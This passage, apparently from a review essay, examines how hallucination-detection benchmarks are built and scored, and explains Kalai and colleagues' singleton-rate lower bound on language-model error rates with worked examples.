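- In a semi-natural set, the errors are still the model's own, but the builder has made them more likely. PsiloQA withholds the text that a model needs to answer its questions, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries on which models are likely to fail.
- In a synthetic set, the builder creates the errors or the misleading evidence directly. FAVA-Bench inserts false statements into text, and FaithEval gives models misleading or incomplete passages.

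These categories describe errors and the conditions behind them, not who wrote the prompts. HaluEval-Wild uses natural prompts but counts as semi-natural because of how they were selected. FaithEval counts as synthetic even though the model under test writes the wrong answers. Questions about invented names could reasonably go in either category, since the tester sets up the error but does not write it.

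Belikova and Rykov define a detector's score as an average over a test set, much as a hallucination rate is an average over prompts:

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\big],\qquad \hat\ell=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

The test set $B$ supplies a prompt $x$, a response $y$, the available evidence $E$ and the correct label $\ell$. The detector $d$ takes the first three as input. Its output may not be in the form the test requires, so $\Pi$ converts it into a label $\hat\ell$. For example, if the detector marks sentences but the test uses one label per response, $\Pi$ might flag any response with at least one marked sentence. $\mu_B$ then scores how well the two labels match. Every step in producing the score depends on $B$, except the detector itself.

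Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong numbers but only 40% of invented details. It would catch 80% of the errors in a synthetic set where 80% are wrong numbers and the rest are invented details, but only 50% of a chatbot's errors if those proportions were reversed. Reweighting by error type would correct for this difference if planted and genuine errors of the same type were equally easy to detect. They may not be, because planted errors can leave clues, such as a changed date that no longer fits the rest of the paragraph.

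The choice of $\mu_B$ can matter as much as the choice of errors. Belikova and Rykov took 154 responses in which several people had marked the hallucinated text, and treated one person's marks as if a detector had produced them. They compared these marks first with the text that a majority of the other people had marked, then with all the text that any of the others had marked. Switching from the first reference to the second lowered the score from 0.288 to 0.071 under a rule that requires identical boundaries, but raised it from 0.410 to 0.750 under their own rule, which accepts any mark inside the reference. They acknowledge that a detector could earn a perfect score under their rule by marking a single character in each hallucinated passage.

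*Mycelium* doesn't test transfer between natural and synthetic sets. Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, and that training a detector on more labelled examples often improves it on similar data but makes it transfer less well to other data. Their experiment is about scoring rules, so it can't confirm either expectation, though both are reasonable.

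Some evidence from translation is encouraging. Xu and colleagues based a detector on altered sentences, and it worked well on natural hallucinations. The detectors that Guerreiro and colleagues used for natural hallucinations also caught most of those caused by altered text. However, both studies used specialised translation models, and many of the errors were translations with almost no connection to the source, which are much easier to detect than a single wrong date from a chatbot.

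Simhi and colleagues tested a smaller change, rewording the prompts but keeping the same trivia questions. They checked whether a model's certainty could separate its hallucinations from its correct answers, and got similar patterns with the original and reworded prompts. This suggests some stability when the wording changes, but the published comparison covers only one model, Mistral, on one dataset. The result doesn't show that a detector tuned on trivia would work on users' requests.

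### A lower bound that depends on the prompts

The theory of Kalai and colleagues gives a minimum hallucination rate without a test, but it does not avoid these problems, because the minimum applies to a particular distribution of prompts, which they call $\mu$.

The clearest result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. Each prompt $c$ has one correct answer, in effect drawn at random from a set of possibilities, and abstaining is always valid. A birthday in a fixed format has 365 possible answers, so the set of wrong ones, $\mathcal{E}_c$, has 364 members. A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

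Suppose the training data contain Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each. The two birthdays that appear only once are singletons, so the singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%. An estimate due to Alan Turing uses this rate as the probability that the next example will be about someone who has not appeared before. The model has no information about such a person's birthday, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

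With $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}\ge \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how much probability the model and the training distribution give to the responses the model considers likely. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, which is why a model can't avoid the bound by always abstaining. If the training data usually give an answer, a model that never answers is badly calibrated, and $\delta$ is large.

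The other terms matter more than the usual summary of the result suggests. The table shows the bound for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect ($\delta=0$).

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No bound (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The familiar claim that a 20% singleton rate leads to at least 20% hallucination is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The approximation is good because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate almost as low as the bound allows, at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples. A miscalibration of 0.1 would lower the minimum hallucination rate from 18.0% to 8.0%. This matters for chatbots because training after the first stage can make a model less calibrated.

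The result assumes that the training examples and the test prompts both come from $\mu$. In the small example, half of all test questions would then be about Einstein. A tester who picked names uniformly at random from a national birth register would ask almost entirely about people the model had never encountered, and a model that always answered would be wrong nearly every time. A tester who asked only about Einstein might find no errors. The training data and the model are the same in all three cases, but the 20% figure applies only when the test prompts come from $\mu$.

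Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and say that even higher error rates may be expected when it fails. That is plausible for unfamiliar prompts, but it is not part of the theorem, and the test about Einstein would be an exception. The 2025 preprint lists prompts unlike the training data as a separate cause of errors. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data and may lead some models to answer incorrectly. The preprint gives no formula for how many errors such prompts would cause.

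A low singleton rate gives a low lower bound on the hallucination rate, but the actual rate can still be high. Kalai and colleagues note in the *Nature* version that books and articles probably have a low singleton rate, because people usually mention them more than once, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that the model may store such facts poorly even when they appear several times in its training data. A tester therefore can't use singleton rates alone to predict which of two subjects will cause more errors.

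An earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) concludes that, under that version's assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass, the total probability of statements absent from the training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this relationship in experiments, and according to the *Nature* paper, the results largely support it. But when the researchers treated the bound as an equation and estimated its coefficients, the estimates varied considerably with the model and the data. The theory helps explain why rare facts cause errors, but it can't be used to convert a rate from one generator into a rate for another.

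The singleton-rate bound gives no minimum for random-token prompts. Practically none of them resemble anything in the training data, so they don't come from $\mu$. Even if a model's training prompts were random strings too, there would be no bound if the valid response were always to abstain. Nearly every string would appear only once, but a singleton counts only if the training data contain an answer to it, and a meaningless string has none, so the singleton rate would be zero. The same is true of questions about invented things.

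Both versions of the paper note that the general argument still works if a model can produce nonsensical strings, as long as these count as errors. This remark applies to nonsense in the model's output, though it could easily be misread as covering prompts made of random tokens.
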